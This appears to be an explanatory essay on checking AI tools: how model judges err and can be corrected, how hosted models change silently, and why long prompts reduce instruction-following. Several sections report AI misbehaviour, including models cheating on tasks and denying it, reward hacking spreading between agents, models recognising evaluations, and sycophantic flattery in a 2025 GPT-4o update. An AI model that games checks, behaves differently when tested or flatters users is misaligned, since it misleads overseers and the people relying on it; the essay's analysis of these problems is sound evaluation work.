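A judge is a language model, so its verdicts vary between runs too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of replies 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair, and it took 11 votes to recover the majority reliably. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality and shuffled their order, so the figure is high for ordinary use and may include some position bias. Lukassen and colleagues (2026) sent their judges the same real user questions twice, and between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed.

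Even small variation in a judge's scores matters when the effect being measured is small. *From weeks to a day*, Saberidokht's account of Airbnb's evaluations, reports that a judge's score for the same data moved by about one percent between runs, while engineers were looking for improvements of one to three percent. Airbnb now stores each verdict and reuses it whenever the same output recurs. More than half of the outputs from competing versions were identical, so this removes a lot of noise, but it also preserves any wrong verdict.

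A model judge can repeat its verdicts consistently and still be wrong. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. These models typically cost 37 times less than the 2026 judges. Six repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the user questions, yet all eight had a position bias. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a small Llama model gave the same score three times in a row for 97.3% of replies, but its scores for writing tasks correlated at only 0.16 with human ratings.

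### Correcting a judge's score

Suppose that 80% of the refund assistant's letters are good. The judge passes 98% of the good letters, but also 40% of the bad ones, perhaps because it overlooks phrases like "your account". It then passes

0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 86.4%

of all letters. The failure rate looks like 13.6% when it is really 20%, and judging more letters only gives a more precise wrong answer. If the shop knows how often the judge errs, it can work backwards:

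share of good letters = (share passed − b) / (g − b)

Here g is the share of good letters the judge passes, and b is the share of bad letters it passes. The result is (0.864 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.80. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges.

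The difference g − b measures how well the judge separates good letters from bad ones. When the share of good letters changes, the share passed changes by only g − b times as much. If the share of good letters fell from 80% to 70%, the share passed would fall by 5.8 points.

To estimate g and b, people have to grade a random sample of letters without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they grade 100, about 20 will be bad, so the estimate of b is based on 20 letters and has a standard error of 11 points. That uncertainty carries over into the correction, which can even leave the shop worse off than if it had ignored the judge.

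An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from the people's grades and adjusts them:

hand-graded share + λ × (share the judge passes among all letters − share it passes among the hand-graded ones)

If the judge passed a larger share of the hand-graded letters than of the rest, the sample was probably easy, and the estimate comes down. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge follows the human grades, and it is near zero for a useless judge. The table gives the standard error for the shop's example, with 100 letters graded by hand and 10,000 by the judge.

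| Method | Judge passes 98% of good and 40% of bad letters | Judge passes 95% of good and 10% of bad letters |
|---|---|---|
| Hand grades only | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Correction formula | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.0 points | 2.3 points |

The correction formula does badly with the lenient judge because it uses the hand grades only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the direct evidence that 80 of the 100 letters were good. Even with the stricter judge and the better method, 10,000 automatic verdicts add only about as much information as hand-grading another 200 letters.

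### Certifying a failure rate

An owner may only need to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into the rate at which the judge should flag outputs, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. A small hand-graded sample therefore makes certification harder to obtain. In experiments that included toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this kept the risk of certifying a bad model at about the intended 5%. The method beat hand grading alone only when the judge was good enough, and the lenient judge in the table would not qualify. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still, but it gives the owner less information about the kinds of errors the judge makes.

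Judges help least with rare failures. Suppose the shop wants to show that fewer than 1% of letters are bad, and the true figure is 0.5%. The lenient judge flags 2% of good letters and 60% of bad ones, so it would flag 2.29% of all letters at the true figure and 2.58% if 1% were bad. To tell these apart reliably, the shop would need to know the 2% rate for good letters to within about a tenth of a percentage point, which would take about 14,000 hand-graded letters. Without a judge, the shop could settle the question by grading about 2,000 letters by hand.

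The same judge could still be useful as a filter. Among 10,000 letters, 50 would be bad, and the judge would flag about 30 of them along with 200 good ones. A person who read those 230 letters could find and fix the 30 bad ones but would miss the other 20.

### When the error rates move

The correction works only if g and b are the same for the letters in the test as for the letters people graded. Suppose a new system prompt produces smoother writing, and the judge now passes 60% of bad letters instead of 40%. If the share of good letters falls from 80% to 75%, the judge passes 88.5% of all letters. With the old error rates, the formula estimates that 83.6% of the letters are good, an apparent improvement over the original 80%.

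Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. Two models answered biology questions with known answers. For one judge, g − b was 0.38 on one model's answers but only 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, one comparison confidently favoured the wrong model. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model, which uses up much of the saving in human labour. Kaplan points out that a judge's blind spots cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same, but a change to the tool may alter them.

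The judge can change too. If it runs on a hosted endpoint, the provider may update it, and a lower score could then come from a change in either the assistant or the judge. To detect changes in the judge, the shop can keep a set of hand-graded letters and rerun the judge on them before each comparison. The same check is needed when the judge's prompt changes.

### Using one unverified tool to check another

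One objection to using a model judge is that it only moves the problem. If nobody can verify the refund assistant, the argument goes, nobody can verify the judge either, and a second judge to check the first would need a third to check it.

The reply is that a judge needs only known error rates. Doctors use imperfect blood tests because researchers have compared them with a better method on enough patients. Likewise, a judge can be checked against letters that people have graded, which ends the regress. Judging can also be easier than writing, especially when the rubric is specific. I find no flaw in this reply, but it means the judge can't be more trustworthy than the human grades it is checked against, and those are less reliable if the graders' criteria drifted.

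Adding more judges is a poor substitute for those grades, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how easily each prompt led a judge to change its verdict. The estimates for typed decision models and 2026 language models correlated at 0.95.

A judge's measured error rate may also not hold when its scores are used to choose between systems. Suppose the shop tries 50 system prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. A prompt scores higher if the judge misses more of its bad letters, so the winner's score is probably too high. The shop could check this by having people grade a fresh sample of the winner's letters.

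### Test items in the training data

Even a perfect judge can give a misleading score if the tool does better in the test than it would in use. One cause is contamination, where the model's training data included the test items or their answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. Public benchmarks are most at risk, and contamination was one of OpenAI's reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. Contamination can also affect tests of judges, and Lukassen and colleagues note that their judges may have seen some of the items, which are all public.

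Test items are usually kept private so that models aren't trained on them. A shop's own emails are unlikely to be in anyone's training data, but the shop can still inflate its score by editing the system prompt until the same 100 emails all pass. It needs a second set of emails that it doesn't look at while editing. A programmer could similarly write the expected answers into a conventional program, but a colleague who read the code would see them.

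### Passing the check without doing the task

Developers train many models by rewarding outputs that pass an automatic check. The training strengthens whatever passes, including shortcuts that avoid doing the task as intended. Researchers call the use of such shortcuts reward hacking, and it can greatly inflate scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Under the standard prompt, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Explicit warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% of attempts to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some of the warnings.

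In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, although all three came out within a week of each other. The worst result was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to the news site InternetUA (2026). Capable models therefore don't have to cheat often, and an owner can avoid much of the cheating by choosing a model carefully.

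A low cheating rate in one setting may not hold in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with six leading models working in teams. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

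Cheating is also hard to count, and asking the model doesn't settle it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, and builds known loopholes into the tasks so that a program can detect their use. This gives a dependable count of cheating through those loopholes, but not through ones nobody thought of.

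The refund assistant has less opportunity to cheat than an agent with access to a computer. But if its model learned in training to produce what graders reward, its letters may sound more helpful than they are. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes the general danger that a failing system's measurements can look the same as a healthy one's. When they do, a good score is no reassurance, and the shop has to check something the score doesn't measure, such as how many customers write back confused.

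### Behaving differently in a test

A tool could also pass a test legitimately and still behave differently in use, if the model recognises signs that it is being tested. Kaplan's review of the research describes models that can often tell when they are being tested. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they wrote that they were being tested. Kaplan also put test questions to two small models and found no sign that the most test-like ones gave different results. But Kaplan cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

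These findings conflict less than they seem to. Nayan and colleagues (2026), also in Kaplan's review, found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model may have one without the other. Knecht and colleagues could study only cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and a small effect in those cases doesn't rule out a larger one when the model doesn't write it down. The evaluator had reason to doubt that the test could reveal worse behaviour in use, but no proof that the model would behave worse.

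Conventional software can detect tests too. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by using on-board equipment to measure emissions while driving on ordinary roads.

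Engineers wrote the code that recognised the test in Volkswagen's cars. Contag, Li and colleagues later found that code and described it in *How They Did It* (2017). Investigators could read the conditions it checked, hold people responsible and confirm that an update had removed it. In a language model, similar behaviour can arise in training without anybody intending it, perhaps because the training rewarded good conduct mainly in situations that looked like tests. Investigators then have no line of code to find. A developer can retrain the model but has to rely on more tests to show that the retraining worked, and the model might recognise those tests too.

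Testing under real conditions, which caught Volkswagen, still works when nobody can read the code. The shop can send real past emails, including their typing errors and irrelevant complaints, through the same harness and endpoint that customers use. It can also have people grade a random sample of the letters that went out. The model's ability to recognise a test doesn't matter for those letters, because the shop picks them only after the assistant has written them.

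## Model changes behind an unchanged name

A failure rate that a shop measures in March describes the assistant as it was in March. The assistant may change later even if the shop changes nothing, because the provider hosts the model and decides what runs under the name in the shop's requests.

Some model names are aliases, which the provider may point at a newer version. Others identify a snapshot, a fixed version whose name should never refer to anything else. A developer pins a model by putting a snapshot's name in the request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that alters its behaviour without the provider disclosing anything that ties the change to a named version and date. Moving an alias is therefore not silent if the provider announces the new version and the date of the switch. A change behind a snapshot's name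 can be silent, even though the name should always refer to the same version.

### Two versions of GPT-4

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American covered the result in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

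The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, that people were mistaking changed behaviour for lost ability. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. They believed both versions were guessing and differed only in which answer they guessed.

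Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. Their composites differed from Narayanan and Kapoor's, which were products of two primes and had no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A program that looked only at the last digit would have scored about 84% on their test, so the score alone is no evidence that the March version did anything better. This doesn't prove that it took that shortcut, and its reasoning was mostly sound in eight replies that the researchers read.

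GPT-4's average reply to a prompt telling it to think step by step shrank from 638 characters to four in the June version. Without that instruction, the earlier version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap in their scores with the instruction came from the June version not following it.

GPT-4's decline on the code-writing test has a similar explanation. The share of its programs that ran and passed their tests as delivered fell from 52% to 10% on 50 easy problems. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, despite being told to return only code. A chat window uses these marks to display code neatly, but they stop the program from running. After the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the June version did better than the earlier one, with 70% of its programs passing compared with 52%.

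Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such a change can still break a product. If the refund assistant's harness requires the first word of a reply to be "REFUND", "CREDIT" or "REFUSE", a model that starts writing "Decision: REFUND" will break the shop's system even if every decision is right. Such a change can also fix a product. Chen and colleagues ran an existing question-answering program that required a fixed reply format. Its score with GPT-4 rose from 1.2% to 37.8% after an update, partly because the March version had often failed to follow the format.

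These differences were larger than ordinary variation between runs. In an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed from March to June. When the researchers ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

Chen and colleagues found the drop from 52% to 10% by comparing two dated snapshots that customers could request by name. Their results show how much two versions can differ. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) incorrectly cites the drop as happening without any version change. The difference would have surprised a customer only if they used a model name that the provider switched from one snapshot to the other.

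### One name tested twice

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, have more direct evidence about a model that changed while its name stayed the same. They studied how chatbots respond to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second model played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, and a judge counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery or support for a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

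In early October 2025, the team tested the model served as gpt-5-chat-latest and compared the results with those from an earlier project that used the same prompts in mid-August. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but in October the human graders found helpful behaviour ahead by about 2.6 to one. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and a difference between the projects' set-ups could explain the reversal. But results for an older model, ChatGPT-4o, stayed about the same over the same period, which makes that explanation less likely.

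According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-5-chat-latest points to the snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. A developer who chose it therefore knew that the model could change, but couldn't tell from the name when or how it had changed. By October, the August results no longer described the model accurately.

### What a pinned snapshot fixes

A snapshot's name identifies a model, while the behaviour a customer sees also depends on everything the provider runs around that model.

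| Layer | Example of a change | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further | Yes, if the provider keeps its word |
| Numerical precision | A host stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory | Often not, since few hosts state the precision |
| Routing | Requests go to a different group of servers | No |
| Safety classifiers | A filter starts to block requests that it used to pass | No, because it runs outside the model |
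| Provider-side prompts | The provider edits instructions that it adds to each request | Only if the provider fixes them too |
| Serving software | New code picks tokens in a slightly different way | No |

Changes to the weights can have the widest effects, because retraining a model for one purpose may alter its behaviour elsewhere. Kaplan cites work by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave humanity, which tests of its code alone would not have revealed.

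Numerical precision matters most when several companies serve the same model. Together AI, which hosts models with public weights, states that it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format. Groq offers the same model without stating its precision. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI published this information. A shop that switched hosts could keep the same model name but get somewhat different numbers in every calculation, which could change the output when two candidate words are nearly tied.

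Safety classifiers are separate programs that look for dangerous requests or replies. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use a fast classifier that scans every conversation for signs of biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Two of the three models also have a second classifier that monitors their internal activity. This second classifier can pause a reply midway and pass it to a separate model, which decides whether to release it. If OpenAI made the second classifier stricter, a customer's harmless email about a broken bottle of drain cleaner might get no reply, even though the model's weights had not changed.

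Provider-side prompts and filters can make one model behave differently in two products. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o through the ChatGPT website and the programming interface (API) that developers use. Harmful behaviour was almost twice as common through the API, while the website version suggested outside help 40 times as often. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have.

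A provider may also change how much a model reasons before it answers. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The model's answers stayed normal with reasoning switched on, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful, but the same weights gave worse answers as the harmful share grew when reasoning was off. A provider that shortened the reasoning to save money could expose a fault that earlier tests could not have found.

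### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can pass a provider's own tests and still be bad. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. It was sycophantic, meaning that its responses put pleasing people ahead of honesty or good advice. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of users' feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

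Before the release, OpenAI ran evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It released the new version because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

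The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because it relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, which were part of what the training had rewarded. People often like flattery at first, so a more sycophantic model would get better ratings.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which removed much of the harm within hours without retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode was short because OpenAI had kept the old model and could switch back to it, which users couldn't do themselves.

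OpenAI didn't announce this GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little detail. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. Developers who had pinned a dated snapshot through the API should not have been affected, since OpenAI describes the change as an update to ChatGPT.

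### Three faults in Claude's servers

Pinning a model version would not have helped with the faults that affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. Complaints that the models had got worse were justified this time, though Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. He adds that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without giving it a new version number.

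The first bug was in routing. From 5 August, Anthropic's system mistakenly sent some ordinary requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% of the total, to servers being prepared to handle a context of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to the way Anthropic spread traffic among its servers caused many more errors, with a peak of 16% of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted in one hour on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message reached the wrong server would probably have later messages sent there too. This gave a minority of customers persistent trouble while most could see nothing wrong. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

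The next problem began on 25 August, when Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an English reply, and generated code could contain obvious errors. Anthropic removed the setting on 2 September.

The remaining bug came from a difference in rounding. Anthropic's models calculate token probabilities in the 16-bit format BF16, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, set some steps to run in a more precise 32-bit format. As a result, two parts of the calculation could produce different most probable tokens, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to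 fix the cause and removed the workaround.

The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and models, the method returned completely wrong results. In the refund assistant's two-token example, if "approved" disappears from the list, only "declined" is left, and the assistant refuses a customer who is clearly entitled to a refund. Whether the bug appeared could depend on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected two other models. The company switched to the exact method, which is slightly slower.

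Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks missed the bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its evaluation scores barely moved. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, and the reports looked like random noise. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations.

The small share of requests affected also made the misrouting hard to detect. Suppose misrouting lowered a request's chance of success from 90% to 70%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points. Detecting that drop would take about 555,000 requests before the change and as many after it, by the formula for comparing two separate samples. Even in the worst hour, when the drop would have been 3.2 points, the test would have needed nearly 1,600 requests in each sample. The test requests would also have had to go through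 the same routing as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), records it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared. Cloudflare's outage two months later affected far more people, but it produced obvious error messages and lasted only about three hours.

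### Reports from 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) attributed another decline to three changes to the products built around its models, and stated that the API was unaffected.

Evidence from later in the year is weaker. In August 2026 a ChatGPT subscriber complained on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, that faults had made long tasks practically impossible since about 19 August. The subscriber also said OpenAI had acknowledged and fixed one regression. This is one customer's account, without the dates, rates and causes that Anthropic published in 2025, and it doesn't establish what changed.

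*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate other models' output and measured how strongly its verdicts influenced those models' behaviour. In May 2026 the average effect over eight runs was 1.176. When the researchers repeated the experiment in June, the effect was exactly zero in all eight runs. They checked that the procedure and the model name were the same and concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

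The difference is far too large to be chance, but it could have causes other than a modified model. Modifying the model would more likely have weakened the effect than eliminated it. Eight exact zeros could also mean that part of the experiment had stopped working, for example because the code could no longer read the model's replies. If OpenAI did cause the change, it may have altered the serving software rather than the weights. Without access to OpenAI's systems, the researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

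### What providers let outsiders check

Abraham and Bucknall examined how far customers can check for such changes. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on what each discloses about changes after release. The table shows the results most relevant to customers who want to pin a model.

| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
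|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| A documented name that customers can pin | 5 |
| A public list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

One person scored the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers independently, so some of the middle figures might differ with another rater. The zero is more secure because the researchers later searched specifically for counterexamples. It means that they found no public way to confirm that a provider serves the system it tested, which doesn't show that any provider serves a different one.

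DeepSeek's model name deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024, and over nineteen months it pointed to ten documented releases in turn. Customers could follow the changes in DeepSeek's release notes, but anyone who relied on the name alone would have used ten different models without changing any code.

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 covers systems it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers, however, request snapshots with names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't state which of these OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to linking its tests to the released product, by stating that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. Even then, customers have only the company's word that the same weights, prompts and classifiers produced a particular reply, because the provider's own software fills in the model name returned with it.

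Customers could test the model themselves to see whether it has changed, but their contracts may restrict this. Six of the nine providers have terms that either restrict benchmarking outright or forbid competitive uses so broadly that the ban might cover benchmarking.

Better identification is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each model version with a content hash, a short code calculated from the version's files. If any file changes, so does the hash. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link they found. A tester can record the hash and later request the same version, but must still trust Replicate to run the files that the hash describes.

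### Whether other hosted services are any different

Rented software can change without notice even if it contains no language model. For example, the refund assistant's harness may get delivery dates from a courier's web service. The shop doesn't know what code the courier runs either, and the courier could replace all of it at any time without telling anyone.

When the programmer pins a release of the date library, the shop keeps a copy on its own machines that nobody else can change. The provider of a hosted model can change it, but the courier can also change its service, so this difference alone doesn't set AI tools apart from conventional software.

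Chishti and colleagues argue that ordinary services usually have version numbers and service-level agreements, which are contracts about matters such as availability, while hosted models have few distinct versions and no specification of their behaviour. The point about specifications is much stronger than the one about versions, which is weak because all nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's study use versioned names. The courier, for example, promises to return a delivery date in a certain format. As long as the date is right and in that format, the shop can ignore any other change the courier makes. If the format changes, the harness will probably report an error on the first request.

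No provider promises exactly what its model will write. A shop that uses a model to write to customers depends on all of the model's judgement and wording, so it can't separate internal changes it can ignore from external ones it must know about. If an update makes the model write "your account" more often instead of "your shop account", every request will still succeed, and the shop may learn of the change only from annoyed customers.

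Changes to hosted AI models are harder to notice than changes to conventional software. They are also harder to undo than a library update, though no harder than a change to another company's web service, since in both cases only the provider can restore the old version. The frequency of changes is weak evidence that AI tools are harder to verify, because many web companies change their code every day, far more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o.

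Some services without language models have the same problem. A search engine can reorder its results overnight, and a business that depends on its ranking has no specification to appeal to. The important distinction is whether a service has an exact specification, and language models have made it common for small programs to depend on services without one.

### When the provider retires a snapshot

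Even a snapshot that never changes is available only as long as the provider keeps running it. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI maintained its snapshots for only a few months, so developers had to keep moving to new ones. Pinning a model to a snapshot lets developers postpone a change in behaviour, but not indefinitely.

The deadline may depend on where the shop buys access. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. Cohere withdrew one of its models in September 2025, and Amazon kept it for another eleven months. A shop can therefore keep using a model for longer by moving to another host, though the new host's precision, filters and serving software may differ. Some hosts choose the replacement for the customer. Groq, according to its release notes, automatically sends requests for certain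 older Llama models to newer ones.

Users can know the date of a model's retirement in advance and test the replacement first, which they can't do with a silent update. Chishti and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with 25 programming prompts and seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Code for databases and logins worked about equally well across versions, but tasks with strict output formats often broke. Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested extra data. They also saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next. They suspected a silent change, but with so few runs, ordinary variation is at least as likely.

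When the refund assistant moves to a new model, the developer has to measure the failure rate again and recheck the model judge's error rates on the new letters. The developer may also need to rewrite the system prompt, which was tuned to the behavior of the model being retired.

Conventional software can become risky to use once it stops getting security fixes, but its owner can keep running it while preparing a replacement and can compare the two at any time. After a provider shuts down a hosted snapshot, the shop can no longer use it. If a customer disputes a refusal from last year, nobody outside the provider can rerun the model that wrote it. A shop that runs a downloaded model on its own machines avoids this problem, because it can keep the weights, serving software and settings together for as long as it has hardware to run them.

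## How prompts, memory and context change behaviour

A shop's refund assistant may start to behave differently even if the shop runs its own copy of the model and never changes it, because any text in the context can change the reply. That text may come from the developer, the customer or the assistant's own earlier letters.

### From 5 instructions to 40

The assistant's system prompt might begin with five instructions: apply the returns policy, state the decision first, give the order number, be polite, and answer in the customer's language. Then a customer mistakes store credit for a card refund, so the developer adds "Always say where the money will go." After the assistant misstates the policy in a letter, the developer adds "Quote the sentence of the policy that applies." When customers complain about long letters, the developer adds "Keep replies under 80 words." A year later the prompt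 has 40 instructions. The developer rarely deletes one, because nobody can tell from the list which instructions still prevent a failure.

A prompt with five instructions has 10 pairs that could conflict, and one with 40 has 780. Some pairs obviously compete, such as an instruction to quote the policy and explain a payment and another to stay under 80 words. A conventional program with 40 rules also has 780 pairs, but a programmer can rule out a pair without testing it if the code for the two rules shares no data, as with formatting dates and rounding prices. In a language model, every instruction feeds into the calculation of every token, so a developer can't rule out any pair by reading the prompt.

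Sculley and colleagues at Google described a similar problem, which they called "changing anything changes everything", in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A trained model mixes its inputs together, so a change to one input can alter how much the others affect the output. They were describing models that are retrained after a change, whereas editing a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. For prompts, the principle is a good guide to what needs retesting, but it doesn't predict how large an effect will be, and many edits change nothing a customer would notice.

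Suppose the assistant follows each instruction 99% of the time. If failures are independent and the rate doesn't change with the length of the list, the assistant follows all 40 instructions in 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67% of its letters. Both assumptions are doubtful. Failures may occur together, for example when a letter in the wrong language also breaks three instructions about wording, which would raise the share of letters with no failures. The success rate for each instruction may also fall as the list grows, which would lower that share.

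*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) measured how often models followed every rule on a list while writing a short essay. A program checked each essay against the rules, which included required words, forbidden words and an exact number of paragraphs.

| Rules | Calculated, at 99% per rule | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 92% | 85% |
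| 20 | 82% | 75% | 83% | 59% |
| 40 | 67% | 24% | 31% | 12% |
| 80 | 45% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

When given 10 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of them in 93.8% of essays. At that rate, it would have followed all 40 rules in 0.938⁴ ≈ 77% of essays, but it did so in only 24%. The added rules were easier on average than the original ones, so harder rules can't explain the drop. However, the essays may not have had enough room to satisfy every rule, because each also had to stay within a fixed range of lengths.

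AI models become less likely to follow each instruction as a prompt includes more of them. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 instructions at a time. Failures on different instructions were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.07 between pairs. But each added instruction cut the average success rate per instruction by about 8%, from 72% for one instruction to 41% for eight. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed every instruction more than half the time only when given six or fewer. Many of the instructions were deliberately awkward, such as avoiding a given letter or writing a sentence that correctly states its own length, so these figures understate how well models would follow instructions for a task like writing a refund letter.

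Vasileva concludes that instructions hardly interfere with each other in pairs, but Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, attribute the decline largely to such interference. They tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions and found 15 contradictory pairs, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. They report that about 12% of the other pairs failed together more often than expected from their separate success rates, although their confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6% doesn't contain that figure. The most troublesome instruction was to write in JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. In one reply, GPT-5-mini obeyed it and so broke four other instructions, including one to use only lower-case letters, and no error message appeared.

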